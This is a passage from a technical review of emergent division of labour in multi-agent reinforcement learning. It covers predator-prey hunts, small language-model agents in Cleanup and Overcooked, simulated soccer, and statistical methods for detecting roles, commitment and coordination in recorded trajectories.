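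One reviewer doubted that "cooperation" was the right word for agents that don't share a reward. Tsutsui and colleagues replied that their behavior may be a more limited form of cooperation. Either way, a group can beat the independence baseline without a shared reward or an obvious blocker, so a high success rate alone is poor evidence of roles.

### The same hunt from hand-written rules

Tsutsui and colleagues then wrote rules by hand for two predators to see whether simple decisions based on distance would produce a similar hunt. Each predator checks which of them is closer to the prey, and the closer one chases it. The chaser keeps away from the edge of the field, drives the prey outwards if the prey is near the middle, and otherwise adjusts its course to the prey's direction of movement.

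When predator 1 is further away, it either takes a shortcut or heads straight for the prey, depending on whether predator 2 is within 0.4 units of the prey (the field is 2 units wide). When predator 2 is further away, it goes to a spot near the top or bottom centre of the field and waits there until the situation changes.

These rules produced behaviour similar to that of the trained pair. They use only current positions and velocities, with no estimate of the other predator's intentions. Two predators can therefore hunt as chaser and blocker without inferring each other's intentions, even if the blocker seems to know where its partner is driving the prey.

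The rules can't show how the roles arose in training, because Tsutsui and colleagues wrote the difference between the predators into the rules and based the waiting spots on the trained agents' behaviour. The rules also don't establish that the trained networks work the same way, because different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour until a teammate does something new.

Tsutsui and colleagues also checked whether the networks' internal activity reflected distance. They used t-SNE, which places activity patterns on a two-dimensional map with similar patterns close together. In predators with shared reward, the maps separated situations by the predators' distances from the prey, although the networks received no direct measure of the other predator's distance. A reviewer pointed out that this is only a correlation, and that a causal claim would require changing the internal activity and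 observing the effect on behaviour. Tsutsui and colleagues toned down their wording in response.

Another check shows that these maps reveal little about decisions. Tsutsui and colleagues trained two kinds of network to imitate the hand-written predators. The networks' maps looked much alike, although the networks differed in how well they predicted the predators' actions and even the best predictions were right only 60–70% of the time.

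A reviewer also objected that the trained networks might still contain an implicit partner model, and Tsutsui and colleagues agreed that this was hard to check. They had first written that the hunt did not need high-level cognition such as "modeling competencies of other agents", but narrowed this to "aspects of theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. The narrower claim is still relevant to the debate about animals that hunt this way. But they also told the reviewers it was certain that their agents do not infer mental states, and the evidence doesn't support that much confidence. The experiment shows that training can produce a blocker without a component designed for such inferences.

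The trained predators also hunted prey that ten people controlled with a joystick. Larger groups of predators again did better, although the prey's movements led to situations quite unlike those in training. The predators' behaviour therefore carried over to unfamiliar prey, but they were still hunting with the teammates they had trained with.

### Division of labour or idleness

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, found both a division of labour and apparent idleness in agents trained by the same method. A blocker may be useful even if it spends much of a hunt waiting, but in other tasks an agent waits because its teammate is doing all the work.

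The agents are small language models, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, that play games on a grid. At each decision, a program lists the actions currently possible, such as placing an onion in a pot. The model picks one, and a planner works out the individual steps. The agents don't send each other messages, but in the kitchen game each model's prompt includes its partner's position and what the partner is holding. All agents use the same base model, whose weights stay fixed. Each also has an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training can change. The training signal is the team's total score.

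In Cleanup, seven agents share an orchard and a river. Apples grow only while the river is clean enough, and the team scores by eating apples, so cleaning earns nothing directly. The team collected no apples before training and averaged 93 per episode afterward. Three agents ate apples, three cleaned the river and ate none, and one hardly moved. Mao and Perrault checked this division in only one training run. They report 57 to 60 apples for each eater, or 171 to 180 in total, which can't describe the same typical episode as the team average of 93.

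The split depended on separate adapters. When all seven agents shared one adapter, the team averaged 0.1 apples. During training the score sometimes jumped to about 55 and then collapsed, as one would expect if every agent cleaned at one time and ate at another. In Commons Harvest, a game that doesn't need different roles, the shared adapter did almost as well as separate ones, with 90 apples against 96.

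Separate adapters were not enough to produce roles. In another version of Cleanup, the models had to write out their actions in a structured format instead of choosing them from a list. All seven agents ate apples, and the one that ate the most changed from episode to episode. Each of these comparisons rests on a single training run.

The same method had a different result in the Overcooked kitchen. In a layout called Asymmetric Advantages, each of the two cooks can reach everything needed to make a soup. The trained pair delivered 6.8 soups per episode, compared with 0.2 without training. But one agent did most of the visible work. About 69% of its choices were to load onions, while the other agent chose to wait about 72% of the time. They never passed anything to each other over the counter.

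Shared reward helps explain this outcome. Mao and Perrault's algorithm compares the team's scores across several episodes and gives both agents the same credit for each episode. When the team does better than average, training reinforces all of its choices, including waiting. The algorithm has no separate penalty for doing nothing, and a second cook who gets in the way may lower the score. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, mention a related problem from earlier work by Hausknecht. If one agent learns a reasonable policy first, its teammate may stop exploring because new behaviour could disrupt what already works.

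Mao and Perrault also tested each cook alone. One delivered 4 soups and the other 2, so both had learned the whole task, and they conclude that the high team score overstates cooperation. Their description of the pair as a worker and an idler may go too far, because together the cooks delivered slightly more soups than their solo scores combined. The second cook may therefore have contributed something, although the comparison is rough because the solo scores are reported without any measure of spread. The share of time spent waiting could also be lower than 72%, since that figure is a share of choices, and some actions take several steps while a wait may take only one.

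In Forced Coordination, another kitchen layout, one cook has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window, so they can deliver soup only by passing items across the counter. The trained pair averaged 7.6 deliveries, which is evidence that the agents had learned complementary jobs. Each agent delivered none when alone, but this isn't evidence of learned roles because no cook can deliver soup alone in this layout.

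Removing an agent and measuring how much the team loses can help separate division of labour from idleness. In Cleanup, removing the three cleaners should eventually stop the apples from growing, even though the cleaners eat none, while removing the agent that hardly moved might change nothing. The closest comparison for the predators is a lone slow predator that rarely succeeded, but it had trained alone and against a different prey. A better test would remove the blocker from a trained pair and let the chaser hunt the same prey.

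Some useful waiting would fail this test. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only on patches where at least one apple remains. Untrained agents stripped all six patches by about step 200, while trained agents kept an average of 2.5 patches alive until the end, at step 400. About two of the trained agents harvested while the rest waited. Waiting helped compared with eating the apples, but an absent agent would have spared the patches just as well, so whether such restraint counts as part of a division of labour depends on which comparison is used.

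Measures of specialisation don't resolve this problem. In their smaller Overcooked experiment, with 48 layouts, Mieczkowski and colleagues found that pairs tended to have either similar or clearly different mixes of actions. But a pair in which one cook loads onions and the other waits would also have very different mixes, and so would look specialised. They used only the best-scoring runs, which makes idle partners less likely but doesn't rule them out.

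### From ball-chasing to teamwork

Roles can also appear late in training, after the agents have all done the same thing for a long time. In an early and influential example, Liu and colleagues trained teams of two to play simulated soccer on a small pitch. The players were simple bodies with two fixed arms, and each learned independently within a population of 32. Teammates and opponents changed from match to match, so an agent couldn't rely on the habits of a single partner.

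At first, the players ran straight for the ball and crowded around it. As training went on, they spread out. The overall frequency of passes stayed flat, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, while interceptions over that distance did not. Long passes are better evidence of teamwork because any two consecutive kicks by different teammates counted as a pass, and two teammates chasing the ball can easily make a short pass by accident.

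Liu and colleagues also set up a test in which a player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and its teammate was on either the left or the right. They compared the same agent after 5 billion and 80 billion training steps, over 100 episodes for each position. With the teammate on the left, successful passes rose from 0 to 76 and interceptions fell from 100 to 24. With the teammate on the right, successful passes rose from 31 to 56 and interceptions fell from 90 to 27.

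To measure how much a player's decisions depended on its teammate, the researchers replaced the teammate's position in the player's observation with alternatives and recorded how much the player's action probabilities changed. After about 5 billion steps, the effect grew and became larger than that of either opponent's position. The tested agent's policy had no memory. Its growing sensitivity to its teammate's position is consistent with reacting to where the teammate is, and doesn't require inferring a plan.

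The players moved from ball-chasing to passing partly because their rewards changed. They received an extra reward for moving towards the ball, which helped them get started and encouraged the early chasing. Liu and colleagues let the weights of such rewards evolve by copying the settings and network parameters of agents that won more matches to other agents. The reward for running at the ball soon lost importance, and the players' behaviour changed with it. However, none of the extra rewards were for passing or spreading out.

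A later project with more realistic bodies, *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), found a similar sequence. The players' measured division of labour fell while they were learning to move and control the ball, then began to rise after about 1.5 billion steps, as they moved from chasing the ball individually to coordinated play. Someone who evaluated these agents only early in training could have concluded that they would never develop roles.

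Teams can learn to pass and still chase the ball. In *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021), agents trained first in simpler stages and then in teams of two. The trained teams passed more than their opponents, including over long distances, but they also moved towards the ball faster. The ball-chasing may have persisted because the agents had learned it early. Whether a team still chases the ball is therefore an unreliable sign of whether it has learned teamwork.

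### Crowding and identity

The three-predator hunts and the bottlenecks in Overcooked suggest that space affects coordination. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) varied space systematically by placing between 2 and 288 agents on square grids of different sizes. Each agent earned a reward for reaching the same goal. Yamaguchi calls the learning fully independent, but all the agents shared one network, which received each agent's identity as part of its input.

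On small, sparsely filled grids, the agents learned to reach the goal reliably. On larger or more crowded grids, success was unstable, rising and falling during training. With further increases in size or crowding, success was close to zero, and the agents were jammed or disorganised. Yamaguchi attributes the instability to the agents' constantly changing policies. The general trend is more informative than the exact borders between these regimes, because Yamaguchi defined high success and stability relative to the other conditions in the experiment.

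When Yamaguchi removed the identity labels on the two smaller grids, the regimes disappeared. Success no longer depended on crowding, and the reliably coordinated regime didn't form. Yamaguchi concludes that this regime requires small differences between agents, which fits the theory of how such differences grow. But success in this task means every agent reaches the same place, and Yamaguchi measured only how often they got there and how close together they arrived. The labels may have helped agents take turns or use different routes, but these measures can't show whether they did. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when agents can learn together than about when they divide a task.

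### Training objectives that ask for roles

Some methods add an explicit incentive to form roles. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent a learned numerical description of its role, which influences its policy, and adds two terms to the training objective that push agents towards identifiable roles and specialised subtasks. *R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025) describes ROMA as the first method to learn such descriptions from agents' observations and histories. Its own method gives agents an extra reward when different roles lead to distinguishable future actions and observations. Its example is two firefighting drones that start with similar observations and may both fly to the same fire unless something makes their futures differ. On StarCraft benchmarks, this method raised win rates by up to 20% over earlier ones. Both papers call the roles "emergent" because training,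 rather than a designer, determines what each role involves. But the objective already rewards agents for having distinct roles, so some differences in behaviour are to be expected even where the task doesn't call for them. These roles are therefore weaker evidence of spontaneous emergence than the predators' division into chaser and blocker, since the predators earned points only for catching the prey.

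## Recorded behaviour: finding roles, commitments and sequences in trajectories

Claims about roles in trained teams are usually based on recorded trajectories. A log contains every agent's position and action at each step, but not its roles or commitments. An analyst has to define these from the positions and actions, and different definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same team.

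### Measuring how differently agents behave

The easiest thing to measure is where agents spend their time. Tsutsui and colleagues' heat maps separated the chaser from the blocker in this way, and in the Cleanup game Mao and Perrault's maps placed the eaters on the orchard rows and the cleaners along the river shore. But an agent standing by the river may be cleaning it or doing nothing, so it helps to count completed subtasks as well. For environments with two tasks, *Individual specialization in multi-task environments with multiagent reinforcement learners* (2019) defines the specialisation of agent $a$ as

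$$S_a=\frac{|t_1-t_2|}{t_1+t_2}$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the number of times the agent has done each task. An agent that did one task nine times and the other once scores 0.8. The measure describes each agent separately, however. Two agents that both do only the first task score 1 each, although the second task remains undone and neither agent complements the other.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the agents directly. Let $P_1(a)$ and $P_2(a)$ be the shares of action $a$ in the two agents' behaviour, and $M(a)$ the average of the two. Then

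$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12\sum_a P_1(a)\log_2\frac{P_1(a)}{M(a)}+\tfrac12\sum_a P_2(a)\log_2\frac{P_2(a)}{M(a)}$$

This is the 0-to-1 measure of specialisation that Mieczkowski and colleagues used in their kitchens. Partial specialisation scores lower than one might expect. If one cook spends 80% of its actions loading and 20% serving, and the other does the reverse, the divergence is only 0.28. With two kinds of action, each cook has to devote about 89% of its actions to its main job for the divergence to reach 0.5, the lowest value at which Mieczkowski and colleagues counted a pair as specialists.

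The researchers sorted the cooks' behaviour into seven actions, such as picking up a bowl or serving soup, and calculated each cook's mix of actions from a test run after training. About 75% of pairs scored at least 0.5, including 49% that scored above 0.9, while 22% scored below 0.1. Waiting is not one of the seven actions, so an analyst also needs the raw counts to tell an idle cook from a busy specialist.

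The result also depends on the length of time analysed. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, give the example of two footballers passing a ball back and forth, who do different things at any given moment but the same things over a longer period. Hu and colleagues therefore average each agent's action probabilities over a window of time steps. They also measure how much the agents' fields of view overlap, because two players can have the same mix of actions in different parts of the pitch.

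A window can also be too long. If two cooks swap jobs halfway through an episode, the divergence is 1 in each half and 0 over the whole. Hu and colleagues found a milder version of this in a StarCraft battle. The agents' actions differed a lot while each looked for a good position, became similar when they all attacked the same enemy, and differed again after the enemy broke up their formation.

### Lasting roles and fresh assignments

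A high divergence within one episode doesn't establish that an agent will do the same job in the next. Suppose two agents always divide jobs A and B between them, so the divergence in each episode is 1. The analyst can pool each agent's actions over many episodes and calculate the divergence again. If agent 1 always does A, the pooled divergence is still 1. If agent 1 does A in 90% of episodes, the pooled divergence is 0.53, and at 50% it is 0. High values within episodes and a low pooled value mean that the team divides the work afresh in each episode.

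Agents that divide the jobs anew each episode can still follow a rule, such as "take the nearest job". An analyst can look for such a rule by tabulating the agents' jobs against their starting positions as well as their identities. This works only if starting positions vary. If agent 1 always starts on the left and always does the left-hand job, the analyst can't tell from the log whether its identity or its position determines the job. Heat maps can hide a fixed role if the landmarks move between episodes, because an agent that always covers landmark 3 will appear to go everywhere.

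*Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025) concludes more than its logs support. In a task where agents had to cover landmarks, each agent reached a different landmark in more than 85% of the final evaluation episodes. In roughly 9%, agents went to the same landmark or never settled on one, often moving back and forth. The paper concludes that the agents "exhibited initiative" and had flexible roles based on preferences. But agents could also get this result if each always went to the same landmark, or if they followed a simple rule about distance. Recording which agent went to which landmark in each episode would help distinguish these cases, though it couldn't show whether the agents had initiative.

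Another test of a lasting role is to remove the agents' names from the log and try to restore them from behaviour alone. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026) examines the more general question of whether unlabelled episodes contain enough information to identify the policy that produced them, and whether this still works when behaviour shifts. One of its datasets is Formula One telemetry. An analyst could restore the names in a team's log only if its members differed consistently, but the difference might be trivial, such as how sharply each agent turns, and unrelated to which agent does which job.

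### From time steps to sequences

A log of a 500-step episode may contain only a dozen completed tasks. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extract these tasks from each agent's rewards and changes of state, and list them in order. They assume the agents have no common clock, so the analyst knows the order of tasks within each agent's log but can link the logs only through tasks that several agents complete together.

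Suppose agent 1 does task A and then C, and agent 2 does task B and then C, which needs both agents. A and B both came before C, but it is unknown which of them came first. Boggess and colleagues draw this as a Hasse diagram, a graph whose arrows run from earlier tasks to later ones. They label each task with the agents that did it, and an algorithm deletes any arrow that the others already imply. The method also generates explanations in words, which use "may" when it is uncertain whether one task has to come before another.

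Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram preserves every agent's actual sequence of tasks. But it covers only one episode, and another may produce a different diagram. An arrow may also record an accidental order, since agent 1 might do A before C when the reverse would work just as well. If A comes first in every episode, the order is more likely to be habitual or required by the task.

Some logs contain no recognisable tasks. *Behavior Graphs* (2026) describes a way to find units of behaviour in such data, using recordings of robots. The method converts each time step into a list of numbers, averages these lists over short windows, and clusters the windows from all trajectories. It then merges neighbouring windows in the same cluster into one segment. Each trajectory becomes a sequence of behaviours, which an analyst might name "reach", "grasp" and "lift" after watching the recordings.

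### Clustering a team and its members together

Clustering each agent's behaviour separately can miss how the agents' behaviours fit together. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) introduces MOHBA (Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer), which describes the team and its members at the same time. It needs only recorded states and actions, not rewards, the agents' networks, or any record of which policy produced an episode.

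The method's encoder networks read an entire trajectory $\tau$ and compress it into a joint code $z_\omega$, a short list of numbers describing what the team did, and an individual code $z^i$ for each agent. Another network predicts each agent's action at every step from the state and that agent's individual code. The state alone is often not enough to predict the action. For example, an agent may head for one hill after one training run and for another hill after the next, even from the same starting point. The individual code must supply the missing information, so it comes to describe how the agent behaves.

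Training adjusts all these networks together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t,i}\log\pi^i(a^i_t\mid s_t,z^i)\Big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z^i\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z^i\mid z_\omega)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_\omega\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z_\omega)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is higher when the predicted actions match the recorded ones. In the second part, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, $q$ is the distribution the encoders output, $p$ is the model's prior, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The sum over agents penalises individual codes that are unlikely given the joint code, which keeps the two levels consistent. The last term keeps the joint codes close to a mixture of bell curves, which encourages them to form groups. After training, the analyst looks for groups of similar codes, plots the trajectories in each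 group, and works out what they have in common.

Omidshafiei and colleagues tested this method on a game with two regions, A and B. Two agents score if both enter A or if they enter different regions, but not if both enter B. Over 50 training runs, each agent learned two behaviours, going to A and going to B, which makes four possible combinations. The method found three main joint clusters, matching the three combinations that score. It also showed that in one run the team's behaviour kept changing because one agent alternated between regions while the other kept to one. Training would discourage the unrewarded combination even between agents that could not see each other, so the absence of a fourth cluster doesn't establish that the agents watched each other during an episode.

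They then applied the method to OpenAI's hide-and-seek, in which two hiders and two seekers can move boxes and ramps. OpenAI had released policies from different stages of training, with human-written labels. Omidshafiei and colleagues chose four stages, labelled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". They recorded 100 episodes from each, mixed them, and ran the method without the labels. The resulting clusters corresponded well to the four labels, both for the teams and for individual agents.

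For the seekers, running and chasing was the most distinct behaviour. Fort building was slightly closer to ramp defence than ramp use was, even though ramp defence followed ramp use in training. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest this is because the seekers can't easily find the hiders during either fort building or ramp defence.

Each label applies to a whole stage of training, so all 100 episodes from that stage carry it, whether or not the hiders built a fort in each one. The match therefore shows that the method can separate four policies by their behaviour, but not that any cluster consists of episodes with fort building. Without OpenAI's labels, an analyst would have had to watch the episodes to name each group.

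The analyst also has to decide how many groups there are. In *ExRole*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) cluster the logged turns of language-model agents, which do exchange messages. Unless team size fixes the number of clusters, they choose it based on how well separated the clusters are and how consistently the same clusters reappear when the algorithm starts from different random values. A program then uses templates to name the roles, and the paper describes these names as interpretations of the clusters.

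### Equal scores, different coordination

Two teams can earn nearly the same reward in different ways. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) measured how often this happens in STAT (Spatial Task Allocation Testbed), a simulation where agents start from the same point on a grid with tasks scattered across it. Each agent selects a task, travels to it, works on it for a fixed number of steps, and then selects another. All agents can see the full state, and they can't collide. If several agents select the same task at once, the closest one keeps it and the others idle for one step.

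Let $n_t(j)$ be the number of agents that select task $j$ at decision point $t$, a step at which at least one agent has to choose. A square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The measures for conflicts, forced idling and assignment diversity are then

$$K_t=\sum_j[n_t(j)>1],\qquad F_t=\sum_j\max(n_t(j)-1,\,0),\qquad D_t=\sum_j[n_t(j)\ge 1]$$

A conflict is a task that attracts too many agents, and forced idling is the number of agents that lose a step as a result. If five agents choose tasks A, A, A, B and C, there is one conflict, two agents idle, and the team covers three different tasks. If they choose A, A, B, B and C, there are two conflicts, but still two idle agents and three tasks.

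Cardei and colleagues trained teams with up to nine algorithms in nine versions of STAT, using five random seeds for each. This gave 276 pairs of algorithms to compare within the same version. In 121 pairs, the average returns (total rewards) differed by at most 1%. Of these pairs, 38 differed in forced idling by a factor of at least two, and 31 differed in conflicts by as much. In nine pairs, at least one of the two measures differed by a factor of five or more.

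One such pair comes from the version with five agents and 100 tasks. It compares independent Q-learning with MAA2C, an actor-critic method with a centralised critic:

| | Independent Q-learning | MAA2C |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 6,106 | 6,090 |
| Conflicts per decision point | 0.101 | 0.016 |
| Agents forced to idle per decision point | 0.154 | 0.017 |
| Tasks completed per step | 0.203 | 0.198 |

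The differences in conflicts and idling are much larger than the variation between seeds, but they take up very little of the team's time. The team assigns at least one task at every decision point, so there can be at most 100 decision points. The independent learners therefore lost at most about 15 agent-steps to conflicts, compared with about 2 for MAA2C. That difference is about half a per cent of the 2,500 agent-steps that five agents have over roughly 500 steps. The independent learners still completed tasks slightly faster.

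Assignment diversity differed less between pairs with similar returns because, in these results, it is mostly another measure of speed. The team assigns each task exactly once, so every team that finishes has the same total diversity. The averages that Cardei and colleagues report are almost exactly the number of tasks completed per step divided by the number of agents, so they add little information about who does what.

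The 276 comparisons are also not independent, because each algorithm appears in many of them. In seven of the nine versions, the algorithms MAPPO and IPPO have identical results on every measure. MAPPO has a centralised critic and IPPO does not, but this may not matter when every agent already sees everything.

Cardei and colleagues also tested whether the agents made conflicting choices because the reward didn't penalise them. They retrained three algorithms with five agents and 12 tasks, subtracting a point for each agent that lost a conflict. Conflict rates fell by 22.4%, 11.7% and 3.8%, while task return, excluding the penalty, changed by less than 0.4%. The penalty therefore changed how the agents coordinated, but task return alone would barely reveal the change.

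Differences in coordination can have larger effects in other tasks. In Level-Based Foraging, where agents must sometimes collect food together, two algorithms had returns of 0.984 and 0.994. About 53% of attempts to collect food failed with the first and 19% with the second, which also collected food 16% faster. Agents can also have few conflicts because they do little useful work. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, MAPPO had far fewer blocked movements than IPPO for this reason, averaging 0.12 deliveries per episode compared with 2.7 for IPPO.

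Agents in STAT logs show perfect commitment because the simulation enforces it. Once an agent has secured a task, the simulation blocks every action except travelling to the task and carrying it out. It also removes the task from the other agents' options. An observer might mistake the effects of these rules for agents keeping promises and respecting each other's claims. The agents learn only which available task to choose, including when several of them choose at once.

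### Commitment times and the re-paired baseline

In tasks such as cooperative navigation, agents can change targets at any time, so the log can reveal when they stopped doing so. The analyst first has to infer a target at each step, for example the landmark that the agent is moving towards most directly. This is ambiguous if two landmarks lie in the same direction. If $g_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s apparent target at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step, its commitment time is

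$$c_i=\min\{t: g_i(s)=g_i(T)\ \text{for every}\ s\ge t\}$$

Take an invented five-step episode:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 heads for | A | A | A | A | A |
| Agent 2 heads for | A | A | B | B | B |

Agent 1 commits at step 1 and agent 2 at step 3, so the lag is 2. The formula gives every log a commitment time, even if the agent picks A or B at random at each step. Such an agent "commits" at step 5 half the time and at step 4 a quarter of the time. An analyst should therefore require the final target to last for a minimum number of steps.

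It's tempting to read this episode as agent 2 giving way to agent 1. To see how much of the pattern comes from chance and common habits, the analyst can combine agent 1's log from one episode with agent 2's from another. The two logs in such a pair can't have influenced each other. Suppose the team plays four episodes with the same layout:

| Episode | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A A A A | A A B B B |
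| 2 | B B B B B | B B A A A |
| 3 | A A A A A | A A B B B |
| 4 | B B B B B | B B A A A |

Pairing each of agent 1's logs with the three agent 2 logs from other episodes makes 12 artificial pairs. The lag is 2 in all of them, as in the real pairs, because agent 1 always commits at step 1 and agent 2 always at step 3, so the lag is no evidence of a connection between the agents. The final targets, however, differ in all four real pairs but in only four of the 12 artificial ones. That proportion would approach one half with many more episodes of these two kinds in equal numbers, so the targets in the real pairs differ more often than chance and habit alone would produce.

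If every episode looked like episode 1, every artificial pair would be identical to the real ones. This would happen if agent 2 ignored its teammate and always passed near A on its way to B. But the logs would be the same if agent 2 turned away because its teammate was heading for A, since its teammate always heads for A. The baseline can detect a response only if the behaviour that prompts it varies between episodes.

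Researchers use similar comparisons to study people acting together. *Interpersonal Physiological Synchrony During Dyadic Joint Action Is Increased by Task Novelty* compares the heartbeats of real pairs with those of 13,260 artificial pairs, made up of people who had never interacted but had done the same task under the same conditions. The artificial pairs are needed because doing the same task could by itself make two people's heartbeats change together. In *Interpersonal physiological synchrony in piano ensemble performance*, the artificial pairs are pianists from different duos who had played the same piece, so the baseline includes any similarity caused by the music.

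For cooperative navigation, this means combining only logs from episodes with the same landmarks and starting positions. Otherwise, real pairs could fit together better than artificial ones just because both agents had responded to the same layout. A simulator can repeat a layout any number of times, but if the policies and environment are both deterministic, every repetition will be identical and the baseline will again be uninformative.

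Even if real pairs clearly differ from a well-matched baseline, the order of events doesn't show which agent responded to the other. In the four episodes above, agent 2 may have turned away because agent 1 had taken its target. But agent 2 might instead always head for a random landmark and switch to the other at step 3, regardless of what agent 1 does. If agent 1 can see at the start which way agent 2 is drifting, it can go straight to the landmark that agent 2 is about to leave. The logs would be the same, but agent 1 would have adapted to agent 2, even though agent 1 committed first.

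Agents can respond to each other and still show a lag of zero. The two agents that started together on a line committed on the same step, although each agent's direction depended on the other's position.

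## Statistical measures: does one agent's past predict another's next action?

Besides re-pairing logs, an analyst can control for what both agents see by first predicting an agent's next action from its own observations and history, then checking whether adding information about a teammate improves the prediction. The analyst can measure the improvement using information theory.

### Conditional mutual information

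Uncertainty is measured in bits. If an agent goes to landmarks A and B equally often, its choice has one bit of uncertainty. If it goes to A 90% of the time, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, because "A" is usually a correct guess. The mutual information between two things is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

Suppose two agents both steer left when an obstacle lies to the right, and right when it lies to the left. If both positions are equally common, the agents' directions share one bit of mutual information, since either direction reveals the other. But an analyst who already knows where the obstacle is learns nothing about agent 2 from watching agent 1. The conditional mutual information, given the obstacle's position, is therefore zero. In general,

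$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=H(Y\mid Z)-H(Y\mid X,Z)$$

where $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains for someone who knows $Z$, and $H(Y\mid X,Z)$ is what remains for someone who knows both $X$ and $Z$.

### Three measures for a pair of agents

Tessera and colleagues used three measures of this kind in their 2026 audit of standard cooperative tasks. Let $A^j_t$ be agent $j$'s action at step $t$, $O^j_t$ its current observation, and $\tau^j_{t-1}$ its history of observations and actions up to the previous step. The measures are

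$$\mathrm{AA}=I(A^i_t;A^j_t\mid O^i_t,O^j_t)$$

$$\mathrm{PIF}_{i\to j}=I(\tau^i_{t-1},O^i_t;A^j_t\mid \tau^j_{t-1},O^j_t)$$

$$\mathrm{DAI}_{i\to j}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(\tau^i_{t-1};A^j_t\mid\tau^j_{t-1})$$

Action-action coupling (AA) measures how strongly two agents' actions at the same step are linked, beyond what their current observations explain. Private information flow (PIF) measures how much agent $i$'s history and current observation improve a prediction of agent $j$'s action that already uses agent $j$'s own history and current observation.

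Directed action information (DAI) measures how much agent $i$'s past helps to predict agent $j$'s action, beyond what agent $j$'s own past predicts, averaged over the $T$ steps of an episode. It does not condition on what agent $j$ observes at the current step, so a response that agent $j$ makes on first seeing agent $i$'s latest move counts towards it.

Tessera and colleagues also divide each measure by the uncertainty about agent $j$'s action that remains after applying the same controls. A normalised score of 0.1 means the teammate's information removes a tenth of that uncertainty.

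### Three perfect teams

Consider three teams that each have to divide jobs A and B between two agents, and that succeed in every episode.

In the first team, agent 1 always does A and agent 2 always does B. In the second, a light shows red or green at random, and both agents see it when they choose. On red, agent 1 does A and agent 2 does B, and on green they do the reverse. In the third, agent 1 picks a job at random at step 1 while agent 2 waits. At step 2, agent 2 sees which job agent 1 has taken and does the other one.

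| Team | Mutual information between the two jobs | AA | PIF | DAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light that both agents see | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leader and follower | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit at step 2 |

The team with fixed roles scores zero because its actions never vary, so there is no uncertainty for a teammate's information to remove. Tessera and colleagues suggest that action-action coupling can reflect agents taking distinct roles, such as heading for different landmarks, but the coupling can only show this if the roles vary. When roles are completely fixed, the normalised score becomes zero divided by zero, which is why the audit marks some scores as undefined.

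In the second team, the light accounts for all the dependence between the agents' actions. In the third, agent 1's choice at step 1 determines agent 2's action at step 2, and agent 2's own past gives no information about that choice, so the directed action information at that step is one bit. The private information flow is zero because agent 2's current observation already shows which job agent 1 has taken.

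Averaged over a 25-step episode, that one bit becomes 0.04 bits per step. If agent 2's action at step 2 was the only uncertain one, the normalised score is 1, the maximum. A single decisive response can therefore look negligible or very strong, depending on which score a researcher reports.

If the second team's light goes out before the agents act, and both remember its colour, their current observations no longer explain why their actions fit together. The action-action coupling then rises to one bit. Reactive agents can't produce this result. Given their current observations, they draw their actions independently, so their true coupling is zero.

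By a similar argument, the true private information flow is always zero in a team that acts without a shared source of randomness, however closely the agents respond to each other. A decentralised agent by definition chooses its action from its own history and current observation, plus any randomness of its own, so someone who already knows that history and observation can't predict the action any better by studying a teammate.

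In practice, Tessera and colleagues have to approximate the histories. They use the network's internal memory state for agents with memory, and a window of recent observations and actions for reactive agents. Combined with the current observation, either one contains everything the policy uses, so the exact value should still be zero. But they estimate the measure from a limited sample, using a method that compares each data point with its nearest neighbours. If the method doesn't fully control for what agent $j$ knew, a teammate's overlapping information can appear to help predict $j$'s action. Positive estimates may still reflect real differences between tasks, but they don't measure how much information passed from one agent to another.

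### Results in 37 scenarios

The audit covered 37 scenarios from seven sets of tasks. Tessera and colleagues trained teams with IPPO and MAPPO, using both reactive networks and networks with memory. This gave four set-ups for most scenarios, each with ten random seeds. The agents did not share parameters.

Estimates of mutual information tend to be above zero even for unrelated data, so the researchers made a baseline by shuffling each agent's actions separately within each episode and recalculating the measures. Shuffling preserves how often each agent takes each action but breaks any connection with the other agents or with earlier events. The table gives the number of scenarios that passed, meaning they scored higher than the average on the shuffled data.

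| Tasks | Scenarios | AA | PIF | DAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle tasks, including cooperative navigation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| StarCraft-style battles, original maps | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| StarCraft-style battles, redesigned maps | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Robots whose joints different agents control | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Hanabi, a cooperative card game | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
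| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 24 | 26 | 30 |

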